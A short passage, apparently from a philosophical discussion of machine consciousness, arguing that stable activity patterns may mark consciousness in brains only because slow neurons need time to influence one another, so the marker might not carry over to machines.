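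This option requires the least extrapolation from the evidence, all of which comes from humans and other animals. But stability would no longer be a computational correlate in the strict sense, which is supposed to hold whatever physical system does the processing. Anyone who wants to apply the marker to machines would first have to find out why stable patterns accompany consciousness in brains, to the extent that they do. If the reason is that slow neurons need time to influence one another, a machine whose parts can access one another's states in a single step might not need stable patterns.
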